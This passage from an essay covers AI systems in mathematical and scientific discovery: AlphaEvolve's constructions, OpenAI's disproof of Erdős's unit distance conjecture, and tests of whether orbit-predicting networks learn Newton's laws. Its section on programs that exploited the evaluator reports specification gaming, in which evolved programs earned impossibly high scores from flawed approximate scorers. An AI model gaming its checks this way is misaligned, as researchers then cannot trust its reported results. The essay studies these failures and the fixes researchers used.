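Some of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touched a central one, one more than the previous record. Other gains depended on expert help. For a problem about sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a long range, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better) until the researchers gave it code for a known construction, the Singer difference set. It then reached 2.6390. The researchers found that experts in a problem's field always got much better results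 than other users.

The paper also reports failures, which makes it a better guide to the method's reliability than successes alone would be. For example, AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, although these may be true. However, the researchers mostly chose problems that suit the method, where finding an object with a good score is itself a result.

Such objects can prove that a value is achievable, but not that it is the best possible. A graph with 175 lines proves that the maximum is at least 175. The proof that it is no higher is the counting argument, which an evaluator of graphs cannot score because it is not a graph. Likewise, no covering of the mutilated chessboard could prove that 60 squares is the limit.

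One experiment exposed a mistake in the researchers' reasoning. They wanted to know which pairs of coefficients make a certain inequality hold for every polynomial of a given degree whose roots add up to zero. They believed they had found all the pairs and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by producing polynomials that ruled out the rest. It could not rule out all of them. Looking at its polynomials, they realised that part of the boundary they had proposed for the valid pairs required real roots of equal size, and an odd number of those cannot add up to zero. Georgiev and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with noticing the oversight, but I think the search satisfied a condition whose consequences they had overlooked, and they noticed this when they read the output. They then conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

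### From examples to formulas

In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve has to write a program that works for every size of a problem. The evaluator runs the program on many sizes and averages the scores. A fixed list of points works for only one size, so the average rewards programs that contain a general rule. The researchers found that rules generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions for small sizes only.

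Their most developed example concerns Kakeya sets. Take a prime p and a three-dimensional grid in which each coordinate runs from 0 to p − 1 and arithmetic wraps round at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a rule that needs at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. With p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula and a proof from the program. AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

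This was a small mathematical advance. The first two terms match those of the best earlier construction, so the only improvement is in the remainder, which the earlier work had not tried to optimise. In four dimensions, most of AlphaEvolve's construction was equivalent to the published one. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, although the language model may have learned related ideas in training. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

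People contributed more to the work on Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction was a useful starting point, but it used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the best previously known. Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

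Output from search mode led to another paper by Tao. AlphaEvolve searched for pairs of random variables that give good bounds in a related problem, the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture. The programs were hard to interpret, but plots of the random variables resembled bell curves. This suggested a general construction, which the mathematicians used to prove how the bound behaves across a family of cases.

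### Varying the ideas

A loop that keeps only its best candidates can benefit from a source whose proposals are worse on average, as long as some of them differ from the rest. Georgiev and colleagues report that experiments using only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than a run that occasionally called a cheaper one. They suggest that the weaker model added variety, but they give no figures for the comparison and did not test this explanation.

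A more careful cost comparison used a problem about functions that was quick to score. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, but its prices were 15 to 30 times lower. If the calls were of similar length, using the cheap model cost between a fifteenth and a seventh as much. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions.

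A hint about what was possible could improve results more than a change of model. In a two-dimensional Nikodym problem where each coordinate takes q values and q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it, without explaining how, that someone had left out about q^(3/2), a much larger number when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately improved to a fixed fraction of that number and eventually matched it. The objective and the evaluator were the same as before, so the hint had presumably led the language model to try other kinds of construction.

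### Programs that exploited the evaluator

Specification gaming occurred here too, because the evaluators for many mathematical problems are only approximate. Some checked that a function was positive by testing a finite number of points, so it could still be negative between them. A few used a cheap language model whose judgements were unreliable.

The clearest example came from the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried. The score compared the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself with the total area under the function. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the areas from its height at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a very jagged function for which the estimates were badly wrong, and so received an impossibly high score. In this case the error was easy to recognise, because an earlier proof showed that no function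 can score above 0.411.

They did not repair this experiment, but they say that next time they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. A computer can calculate the areas for such functions exactly, so this would limit the search to functions the evaluator can score correctly. The same restriction had worked well on their other problems of this type. For some problems, they could choose between a fast evaluator that made rounding errors and a slow one that used exact fractions.

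In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) took precautions of this kind while using AlphaEvolve on three open problems. One problem was to reconstruct a graph from copies of it, each with a different point deleted and the labels removed. His first evaluator for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines, compared graphs by a quick numerical fingerprint. Different graphs can share a fingerprint, so a program might have learned to match the fingerprint without finding the right graph. He switched to exact comparisons, shuffled the labels five times for each graph, and counted only the worst of the five scores.

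Bérczi's work on Latin squares shows a subtler problem with scoring. A Latin square is a grid in which every row and column contains each symbol once. Each square has a sign, +1 or −1, that depends on the order of its symbols. The Alon–Tarsi conjecture states that, for any even grid size, the signs of all the Latin squares of that size do not add up to zero. One way to prove it would be to pair off squares of opposite sign, which cancel, and show that all the squares left over have the same sign. Bérczi therefore scored programs mainly on how often they turned a test square into one of opposite sign and, when applied again, restored the original. A secondary score measured how strongly the leftover squares favoured one sign.

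The first evolved program got full marks on the secondary score for all five grid sizes, partly by using moves labelled "sabotage", which deliberately preserved the sign in a few cases. However, at four of the sizes only one test square was left over, and a single square is bound to be one-sided. For the largest grids, with 26 rows, the reported success rate of 75% implies only four test squares.

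The main score was also an imperfect guide. Bérczi points out that if a program reversed the sign of every square, the total would be zero and the conjecture would be false. In a later experiment, after he began scrambling the rows, columns and symbols, a program reversed the sign of every test square with 12 or 14 rows. Other mathematicians have already proved the conjecture for those sizes, so the program must fail on some squares that he did not test. A proof based on this approach would have to be about exactly those squares.

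### Who changed the representation

People decided to search over programs. Georgiev and colleagues developed search mode after the failure with jagged functions. At that stage, each call to the language model produced only one function, and waiting for those calls was the bottleneck. To get more from each call, they also scored thousands of simple variations of the function, but their fixed list of variations restricted the search. In search mode, the evolved programs determined which variations to try. This fits Aenugu's account of people looking for a new representation when progress takes too many resources.

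AlphaEvolve chose the methods within the space of programs, and some included a new representation. In Bérczi's other version of the reconstruction problem, the points belonged to two groups and lines connected only points in different groups. After about two days, AlphaEvolve had found a program that recovered all 1,420 test graphs.

The program starts by counting lines. If the graph has n points, each line is missing from only the two copies in which one of its ends has been deleted, so it appears in n − 2 of them. Adding up the lines in all the copies and dividing by n − 2 therefore gives the number in the original. Subtracting the number in any one copy from this total gives the number of neighbours the deleted point had. The program then works out how many neighbours each of those neighbours had, and sorts the points into types.

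It chooses the lines by treating each possible line as a channel in a network. Each point in one group has to send out a certain number of units, and each point in the other group has to receive a certain number. Each channel has a numerical cost, which is lower if the copies suggest that the line exists. Meeting the sending and receiving requirements at the lowest total cost is a *minimum-cost flow* problem, for which fast methods already exist. Early programs added lines greedily to give each point the right number of neighbours, and many of their graphs were wrong.

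The system made this change of representation, as its program shows. Bérczi's score compared copies, numbers of neighbours and numbers of lines, with no reference to flow. As with the solver that counted rooks, selection favoured the better description. Minimum-cost flow is a standard technique for choosing links under quotas, so the language model probably matched a known idea to the problem rather than inventing one. Georgiev and colleagues similarly consider AlphaEvolve good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

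The perfect test score does not prove that the method works on every such graph, and Bérczi presents its wider success as a conjecture. Li (2026) similarly argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that, for systems of this type, passing a program's tests supports the claim that a candidate meets the stated constraints but does not by itself explain why it works.

AlphaEvolve could not change what Bérczi calls the harness, the code that contains the test cases, the rules for a valid answer and the score. He describes it as "immutable mathematics" because changing it would change what the experiment means, whereas changing the evolved program changes only the search strategy. He gives the mathematician three jobs: designing a harness whose score reflects the intended problem, turning the resulting programs into conjectures or sketches of proofs, and supplying the arguments that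 lead from tests to theorems.

Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each problem, closing loopholes in the harness and revising its tests and scores between runs. Google's Gemini models suggested and wrote parts of the harnesses, and their summaries of each run helped him find mistakes and decide what to redesign. Language models therefore had some part in reformulating these problems, but outside the evolutionary loop. Inside the loop, revealing a flaw in the score gave a program no advantage unless it also scored well, and Bérczi had to recognise the flaw and write a better harness.

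## The unit distance problem: a geometric question answered with number theory

AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score each candidate, but a language model that writes proofs can also work on questions about infinitely many cases. A famous example is the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that a suitably scaled square grid is close to the best arrangement, and most specialists believed him. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal language models had disproved the conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The proof uses algebraic number theory, the study of how numbers factor in systems larger than the whole numbers.

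### Erdős's grid

Let ν(n) be the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours, and counting neighbours for every point counts each pair twice.

Erdős kept the grid and changed which distance counts as one unit. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so moving 1 across and 8 up covers a distance of √65, and so does moving 4 across and 7 up. Swapping the two numbers or changing their signs gives 16 such moves in total. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives each move length 1, so a point well inside the grid has 16 unit neighbours instead of 4. A grid of 100 by 100 points then has 72,144 unit pairs, compared with 19,800 at the ordinary spacing.

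The 16 moves come from the way 65 factors in the *Gaussian integers*, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. If the plane is treated as the complex plane, a step w has length 1 when w·w̄ = 1, where w̄ is w with the sign of its imaginary part reversed. What's new's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog, starts from this equation. The squared length of a + bi is likewise (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b². Now 65 = 5 × 13, and both primes split in two:

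5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a step of squared length 65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and multiplying each by 1, i, −1 or −i gives all 16 moves.

Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 splits like this, so bringing in 17 doubles the number of moves to 32. The moves also get longer, however, and they still have to fit inside the grid. The best balance gives

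ν(n) ≥ n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some positive constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero, although very slowly, since log log n does not reach 10 until n has more than 9,500 digits.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does better than this formula with a larger constant in place of c. A weaker version says only that the exponent tends to 1. The proven upper limits are much higher. Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points, which implies that ν(n) grows no faster than n^(3/2). Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and no one has lowered it since. People believed the conjecture partly because of results about other ways of measuring distance. In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison points to a 2025 theorem that, for typical alternatives to ordinary distance, the number of unit pairs grows no faster than n log n.

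### Replacing the Gaussian integers

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that there is a fixed δ > 0 for which

ν(n) ≥ n^(1 + δ)

for infinitely many n. Like Erdős's argument, the proof gets many steps of equal length from the different ways of choosing factors. It gets more of them by leaving the Gaussian integers for larger number systems.

A *number field* is a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and a fixed quantity of ordinary fractions describes each number. That quantity is the field's degree. The numbers a + bi, with a and b fractions, form a field of degree 2. Allowing √2 as well gives the numbers a + b√2 + ci + d√2·i, which form a field of degree 4. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a prime such as 5 can split into f pairs of factors instead of one pair. There are then 2^f ways to choose one factor from each pair for a single prime,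 and 2^(tf) ways for t primes.

These larger systems are difficult to use because their numbers crowd together. The number √2 − 1 is about 0.41 and its fifth power is about 0.012, so even a tiny disc in the plane contains infinitely many numbers of this type. The proof avoids this by tracking each number's counterparts, such as the one obtained by replacing √2 with −√2. The counterpart of that fifth power is about −82. If a number and all its counterparts must stay below a fixed size, only finitely many numbers qualify. Geometrically, each number becomes a point in a space of 2f dimensions, where the points are properly spaced, and the proof takes those inside a bounded window. It then discards all but two of the dimensions, which puts the points back in the plane with no two on the same spot.

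The steps between the points must have length 1 in the plane and in all the discarded dimensions, or they would lead out of the window. Dividing a number by its complex conjugate produces such steps. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Since the t primes stay the same while the field grows, all the steps can share one fixed denominator.

Not every choice of factors corresponds to an actual number, because unique factorisation fails in most number fields. Mathematicians repair it with *ideals*, collections of numbers that stand in for the missing factors. The ideals fall into h classes, and two ideals in the same class differ by an actual number. At least 2^(tf)/h of the choices must share a class, and comparing them with one another yields at least that many steps. If h is at most H^f for some constant H, then

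number of steps ≥ (2^t / H)^f.

If 2^t is larger than H, the number of steps grows exponentially with f. The number of points in the window also grows at most exponentially with f, so each point has on average at least n^δ unit neighbours for a fixed δ > 0, even after allowing for steps that cross the window's edge. In Erdős's grid f is always 1, so the only way to get more steps is to use more primes, which makes the denominator larger.

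The model still needed fields of unlimited degree in which the same t primes split completely and h never exceeds H^f. It found them in *class field towers*, chains of fields in which each one extends the last in a restricted way that keeps h within this bound. Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that some of these towers never end. By their criterion, the group that describes a tower is infinite if it has d generators and at most d²/4 relations. In the model's version, forcing one more prime to split throughout the tower adds three relations, so the model could force about d²/100 primes to split and stay well under the limit. If the construction starts from ℓ primes, t grows like ℓ² while log H grows only like ℓ·log ℓ, so 2^t exceeds H for large enough ℓ.

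### The size of the gain

The model's proof gives no value for δ. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, simplifies the argument so that a single splitting prime, 101, is enough. This version gives a δ of about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. With this δ, n needs about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the factor n^δ reaches 2.

*An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised δ to 0.014. Among other changes, Sawin allowed primes that split only partly, which let him use much smaller primes. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports his estimate that the gain is roughly one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. Sawin also showed that the method cannot raise the exponent above about 1.243 unless its central steps are improved, so the gap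 below 4/3 will remain for now.

A program that evolved sets of points and counted their unit pairs would have had no reason to move away from Erdős's grid. In the usual analysis of the grid, c is about 0.69. With that value, and going by the leading terms alone, the grid is guaranteed more unit pairs than Sawin's construction until n has something like 10²¹ digits. The new representation is better only in the limit, and showing this required a proof.

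### What the record shows about the idea

The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. The published paper has no human author.

Another AI system wrote the prompt, which asked for a proof or a disproof of Erdős's bound, gave both options equal standing, and ruled out partial progress. The prompt did not mention number fields. An automated grader judged the answer probably correct before any person looked at it closely. Alon and colleagues say that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help improve the exposition.

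OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is 125 pages long. It starts from Erdős's grid as the construction to beat. It then tries a high-dimensional cube flattened into the plane, which gives only about n log n unit-distance pairs, and the corners of regular polygons, which do no better than the grid. Several attempts to prove an upper bound also fail. On the sixth page, it notes that any best arrangement can be given coordinates that solve polynomial equations, possibly of enormous degree. The enormous degree first looks like an obstacle, then like something that might be a source of counterexamples, and the document decides that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

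The idea developed in steps rather than in a single flash of insight. Three pages earlier, the same text tries algebraic numbers of higher degree and abandons them because their counterparts grow too fast. Immediately after the remark, it raises the concern that this growth will cancel the gain. Much later, when the proof is nearly complete and uses towers whose degrees are powers of 2, it switches to powers of 3 to avoid some technical complications. The mathematicians switched back because they found powers of 2 slightly simpler.

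The document is a rewritten summary, so its neat turn from obstacle to opportunity may come partly from the rewriting. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI did not release the original output. That is true of the reasoning, but OpenAI did publish the model's final answer word for word. The final answer is stronger evidence because it is almost entirely about number fields, which the prompt did not mention.

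After the proof was verified, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of computation and charted how often they succeeded. Repeated success on one problem can show that the first proof was more than luck. But it is weak evidence of how often such a model solves open problems in general, because OpenAI picked this one from the collection after seeing the result. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, similarly complains that the published success leaves out all the times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong.

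### Reframing or generalisation?

The question and the wording of the prompt stayed the same throughout, but the description of the candidates changed from arrangements of points in the plane to projections of lattices of increasing dimension. If this was a reframing, it was a change of representation, and according to the published record, the model made it.

The best argument for calling the model's construction a reframing comes from Sawin's contribution to the companion paper. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number field and take more and more of its points. Sawin works out that this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. A mathematician who tried it would see no sign that the field matters, and so no reason to try a sequence of fields. Mathematicians also generally believed that there was no counterexample to find. The model's construction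 instead keeps the size of the window fixed and lets the degree of the field grow.

One argument against calling the model's approach a reframing is that number theory had been part of the problem since 1946, when Erdős gave a construction that depended on how whole numbers factor. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that his upper bound came from another field, graph theory. The model's tools were not new either. Alon and colleagues trace the argument about classes of ideals to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and the towers with prescribed splitting to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Other mathematicians had already used lattices from such towers to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres.

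Jacob Tsimerman's experience further weakens the claim of novelty. He had looked for a counterexample himself, using a varying family of number fields whose degrees stayed bounded. He also thought of the crucial change, letting the degree increase, but did not pursue it. He found the prospect "very scary", since so many quantities change at once and such attempts often fail.

The solution partly meets McCarthy's test for creativity, which is that a solution uses concepts absent from the problem and the general knowledge around it. People who worked on the problem commonly knew the Gaussian integers, and moving from them to other number fields is a standard generalisation, but infinite class field towers were well outside that knowledge. Erdős had already turned the geometry into number theory, so describing the model's contribution that way credits it with his step. Only the narrower step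 of fixing the primes and letting the field grow deserves to be called reframing. Arul Shankar observes that number theorists who study statistics of fields often make this switch, but that using a class field tower for it is much less common.

People chose the question, but that is evidence only against the claim that the system changed its objective, which nobody has made. OpenAI itself says that people choose the problems that matter.

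### Where the mathematicians differ

The nine mathematicians agree that the proof is correct and impressive, but disagree about how original it is. Shankar reads it as evidence that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Timothy Gowers is more reserved, although he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. When he first heard the news, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a machine reaching a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

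Gowers tries to make this difference measurable. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof from k bits of hints in time t. The proof's difficulty is then something like

2^k + t,

because an expert without the hints could work through all 2^k possible ones. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. It takes one bit to write down, but it was worth more than that to people who were confident that none existed. A further hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's celebrated work on the related question of how few different distances n points can have. He admits that he is speculating and that he lacks the background to assess the number theory in detail.

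A short list of hints is not evidence against a reframing. "Colour the squares" would also be a very short hint for the mutilated chessboard problem. Gowers recognises this difficulty and would adjust the measure for hints that are brief but surprising.

Wood goes further than Gowers. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as long on it as they spent on the model's proof. But telling them to look for a counterexample already gives them Gowers's first hint, and gathering number theorists for the task gives them part of the second. Wood says nobody had any particular reason to do either. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Even with the outline, one has to choose the size of the primes, the size of the window and how much splitting to demand, and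 he considers the construction intimidating to carry out.

They also explain the eighty-year delay differently. Thomas Bloom thinks four unlikely things had to coincide in one good mathematician: serious time spent on the problem, a real attempt to disprove the conjecture, faith that other number fields could help, and enough class field theory to finish. Daniel Litt suspects that researchers had anchored on the wrong belief, or that specialisation had kept the right ideas from them, and he thinks either should cause some discomfort. Tsimerman puts more weight on stamina, since a machine can pursue a treacherous line of argument for longer without being overwhelmed. On his account and Bloom's, the model's advantage came more from following a new representation through than from seeing it.

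Noga Alon is the most enthusiastic about the result's value. He thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and he calls the solution an outstanding achievement. Bloom's surprise faded somewhat when he learned that the solution was a counterexample, and again when he saw how naturally it extended Erdős's grid. He gives a "moderated yes" when asked whether people now understand discrete geometry better, because number theory turns out to be more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected, but the proof brings no new geometric tools.

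Victor Wang and Wood raise the question of credit. Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows the model drawing on Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work, and he asks whether authors who post their papers freely intend them to be used this way. Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. If a person had left out those references, she says, readers would assume that the person had arrived at the ideas independently. Readers can't assume this of a model trained on the literature, so it is hard to tell how much of the new representation it found and how much it remembered.

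### Other open problems

Most of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were much easier. Bloom's website lists around 1,000 Erdős problems, and The Decoder cites Tao's estimate that about 380 had been solved by September 2025. Roughly 50 more were solved in early 2026, some by people, some by AI systems and some by both together. Several of the solutions took a few pages or were no harder than a challenging homework exercise. In April 2026 Bloom published a list of ten hard Erdős problems to show that not all the remaining problems were this easy. The list included the unit distance problem, which the model solved a month later.

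Human mathematicians, including Bloom and Sawin, have since used similar techniques on Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how many different sums and products a set of numbers must produce. In a *New Scientist* quote reprinted by Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom explains that people try a bit harder once they know that something might be possible. Sawin also tried to extend the method to the number of distinct distances and to unit distances in three dimensions, but met serious obstacles in both. In the distinct-distance problem, a prime of size p improves the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, which is too little to offset the disadvantage of a larger field.

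A growing list of problems solved by AI would not by itself show that the pattern is repeating. Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on lists of problems and keeping the ones they solve, so the total will rise with the amount of computing even if every proof uses its own field's standard methods. A later proof resembles this one only if its main concepts were missing from the question and the obvious extension of earlier work fails. Checking the second condition takes a specialist. For the unit distance problem, Sawin did this by calculating that a fixed field reproduces Erdős's bound.

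## Scientific hypotheses: prediction within given variables and the search for new ones

The number fields that settled the unit distance problem were already in textbooks, and a proof could show that they worked. Scientists who study diseases or planets often face a harder problem, because the quantity they need may be missing from their data. In the 2026 essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta argues that AI systems trained to predict stay within the variables they receive. Such a system could become extremely accurate and still never find the missing quantity.

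### Farr's cholera records

The physician William Farr mapped deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak and found that they fell steadily with height above the Thames. Like most doctors of his time, he blamed disease on bad air, so he concluded that harmful vapours collected in low places. But the low districts were also closer to the Thames, which was contaminated. Djajadikerta grants that a model trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest. But he argues that it could not have produced the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded one.

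Farr's tables did include the water supply, as one of eight possible explanations for the death rate in each of 38 districts. When Bingham, Verlander and Cheal reanalysed the figures in 2004, they found that elevation, water supply and poverty each had a separate effect, and that water supply arguably deserved the closest attention. A better statistical method could therefore have pointed to the water without any new data. But it would not have identified the microorganism, which Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch needed microscopes and culture dishes to establish.

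The objective of both analyses is to predict deaths. Giving more weight to a column already in the table is ordinary search, but adding a column for an organism nobody has seen changes the representation. Germ theory later changed the objective too, because doctors could ask how to kill the organism instead of which districts to avoid.

Djajadikerta's argument rests on four claims:

- Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing their prediction error on data whose inputs and labels people defined in advance.
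- A system trained in this way cannot form concepts that its data lack.
- A paradigm shift, meaning a change in a field's basic framework, replaces the existing concepts with simpler ones.
- When a new framework first appears, the evidence may not favour it over the old one.

The claim about paradigm shifts is partly a definition, while the others are empirical. The description of training is fair for a model that learns from a fixed dataset, but less so for an agent that can collect more data. The argument depends mostly on the claim that systems cannot form new concepts, which researchers can test by experiment.

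The history of physics partly supports the claim about early evidence. Around 1900 most physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink just enough to hide this motion. Albert Einstein instead dropped the ether and assumed that light has the same speed for all uniformly moving observers. Both theories explained the known measurements about equally well, so a score based on prediction error would not have favoured Einstein's.

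A score can reward simplicity as well. The minimum description length principle, which Djajadikerta mentions as one way of doing this, prefers the theory H with the lowest value of

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write the theory down and L(D | H) is the number needed to record the data D once the theory is known. If two theories predict the data equally well, the shorter one wins. But simplicity can mislead. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, was simple, fitted what physicists knew, and was wrong. The length of a theory also depends on the language in which someone writes it. A theory that needs a new concept has to pay for defining it, and may look long until the concept has proved useful elsewhere.

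Djajadikerta expects the same difficulty in "AI scientists", programs that carry out research projects from reading the literature to drafting the paper. These programs have to rate their own ideas, often through simulated peer review, and he thinks a reviewer trained on existing science would rate a real reframing poorly. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment in which such a program produced a good reframing and then rejected it.

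### A model that predicts orbits

Djajadikerta's best experimental evidence comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from general laws of motion and gravity, which also apply to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits would also arrive at Newton's laws.

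The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and gave each body's position at intervals of a week or six months. The network was a transformer, the design used for most large language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It learned to predict the next position in each sequence. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet had not moved.

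Newton's law gives the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned new tasks from a few examples. Suppose it already describes an orbit by masses, positions and velocities, as Newton would. It should then quickly pick up any simple function of those quantities. The researchers made 100 small datasets from such functions, trained a copy of the network on each, and examined how the copies filled in answers they had not seen. For comparison they used an "oracle", a simple model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

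The researchers then tested whether the network could predict the force itself. After seeing the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to look for a short formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three did not include the distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from an oracle that estimated the force from the two most similar known states.

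A fair objection to this test is that the force on a planet cannot be worked out from the orbits in the training data alone. The force depends on the planet's mass, m₂, but the planet's acceleration is F/m₂ = G m₁/r², so m₂ cancels out and a heavy planet follows the same path as a light one. The orbits therefore contain almost no information about m₂.

Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection. In the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass did not matter. When they tested the strength of the force, they gave the network two known values from every system, enough to fix the constant G m₁m₂. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each one visibly moves the other, and this time the formula was m₁/eʳ. The failure persisted through all these changes, so the missing masses cannot be the whole explanation.

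An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn what helps them predict what comes next. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves until nearly all the moves they predicted were legal. They then had one of them reconstruct the board. It put many pieces in the wrong place, but its incorrect boards often allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept the part of the position that mattered for predicting the next move and lost much of the rest.

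A system that has learned a law may still not use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were poor, even though Newton's law appears throughout the text they learn from. This was a small test on five solar systems.

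### From ellipses to forces

Djajadikerta writes that the orbit model acquired no representation of gravity, but Vafa and colleagues tested its behaviour on new tasks and did not examine its internals. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues did examine the internals, and they attribute the failure to how the researchers had set up the problem.

Vafa and colleagues gave the original network coordinates as arbitrary labels instead of numbers. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and labelled each one separately, so the network had to learn during training that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues tested how well it had learned this geometry by trying to recover each bin's position from the network's internal representation. The fit was only moderate, with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect), and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network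 without an accurate representation of distance has little chance of finding a law that divides by the distance squared.

They therefore trained smaller networks on the coordinates themselves, adding random noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to correct small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than ones that used bins. When the networks were given 100 past positions, their internal activity encoded the length, width and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. The fit for the force was about 0.9, so the networks had learned Kepler's description of the orbit but not Newton's.

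Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the two most recent positions. The fit for the force rose to about 0.999, and the fit for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason is visible in a standard approximation to Newton's equation. Let **r**(t) be the planet's position at time t, Δt a short time step and M the mass of the sun. Then

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³ · Δt²

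The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that accurately predicts the next position from only two earlier ones has to compute something close to that last term, so finding the force inside the network is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs two.

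The networks with longer memories also made better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An optimiser that chose memory length by prediction error would therefore have selected networks that used ellipses over those that used forces. Newton's description is useful for other problems, such as predicting the path of a spacecraft firing its engines, but the score didn't measure performance on those.

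Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only quantities that someone thinks to look for, and that the network never produces an equation. Their simulations were also simpler than the original simulations, with a single time step and the same sun throughout. Liu and colleagues did not show that the two-position network can apply the force to new tasks, the ability Vafa and colleagues had tested.

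Even so, the ellipses count against the strongest version of Djajadikerta's argument. The training data contained only positions, but the networks formed measures of an orbit's length and width because these helped to predict the next position.

### Programs that search for laws

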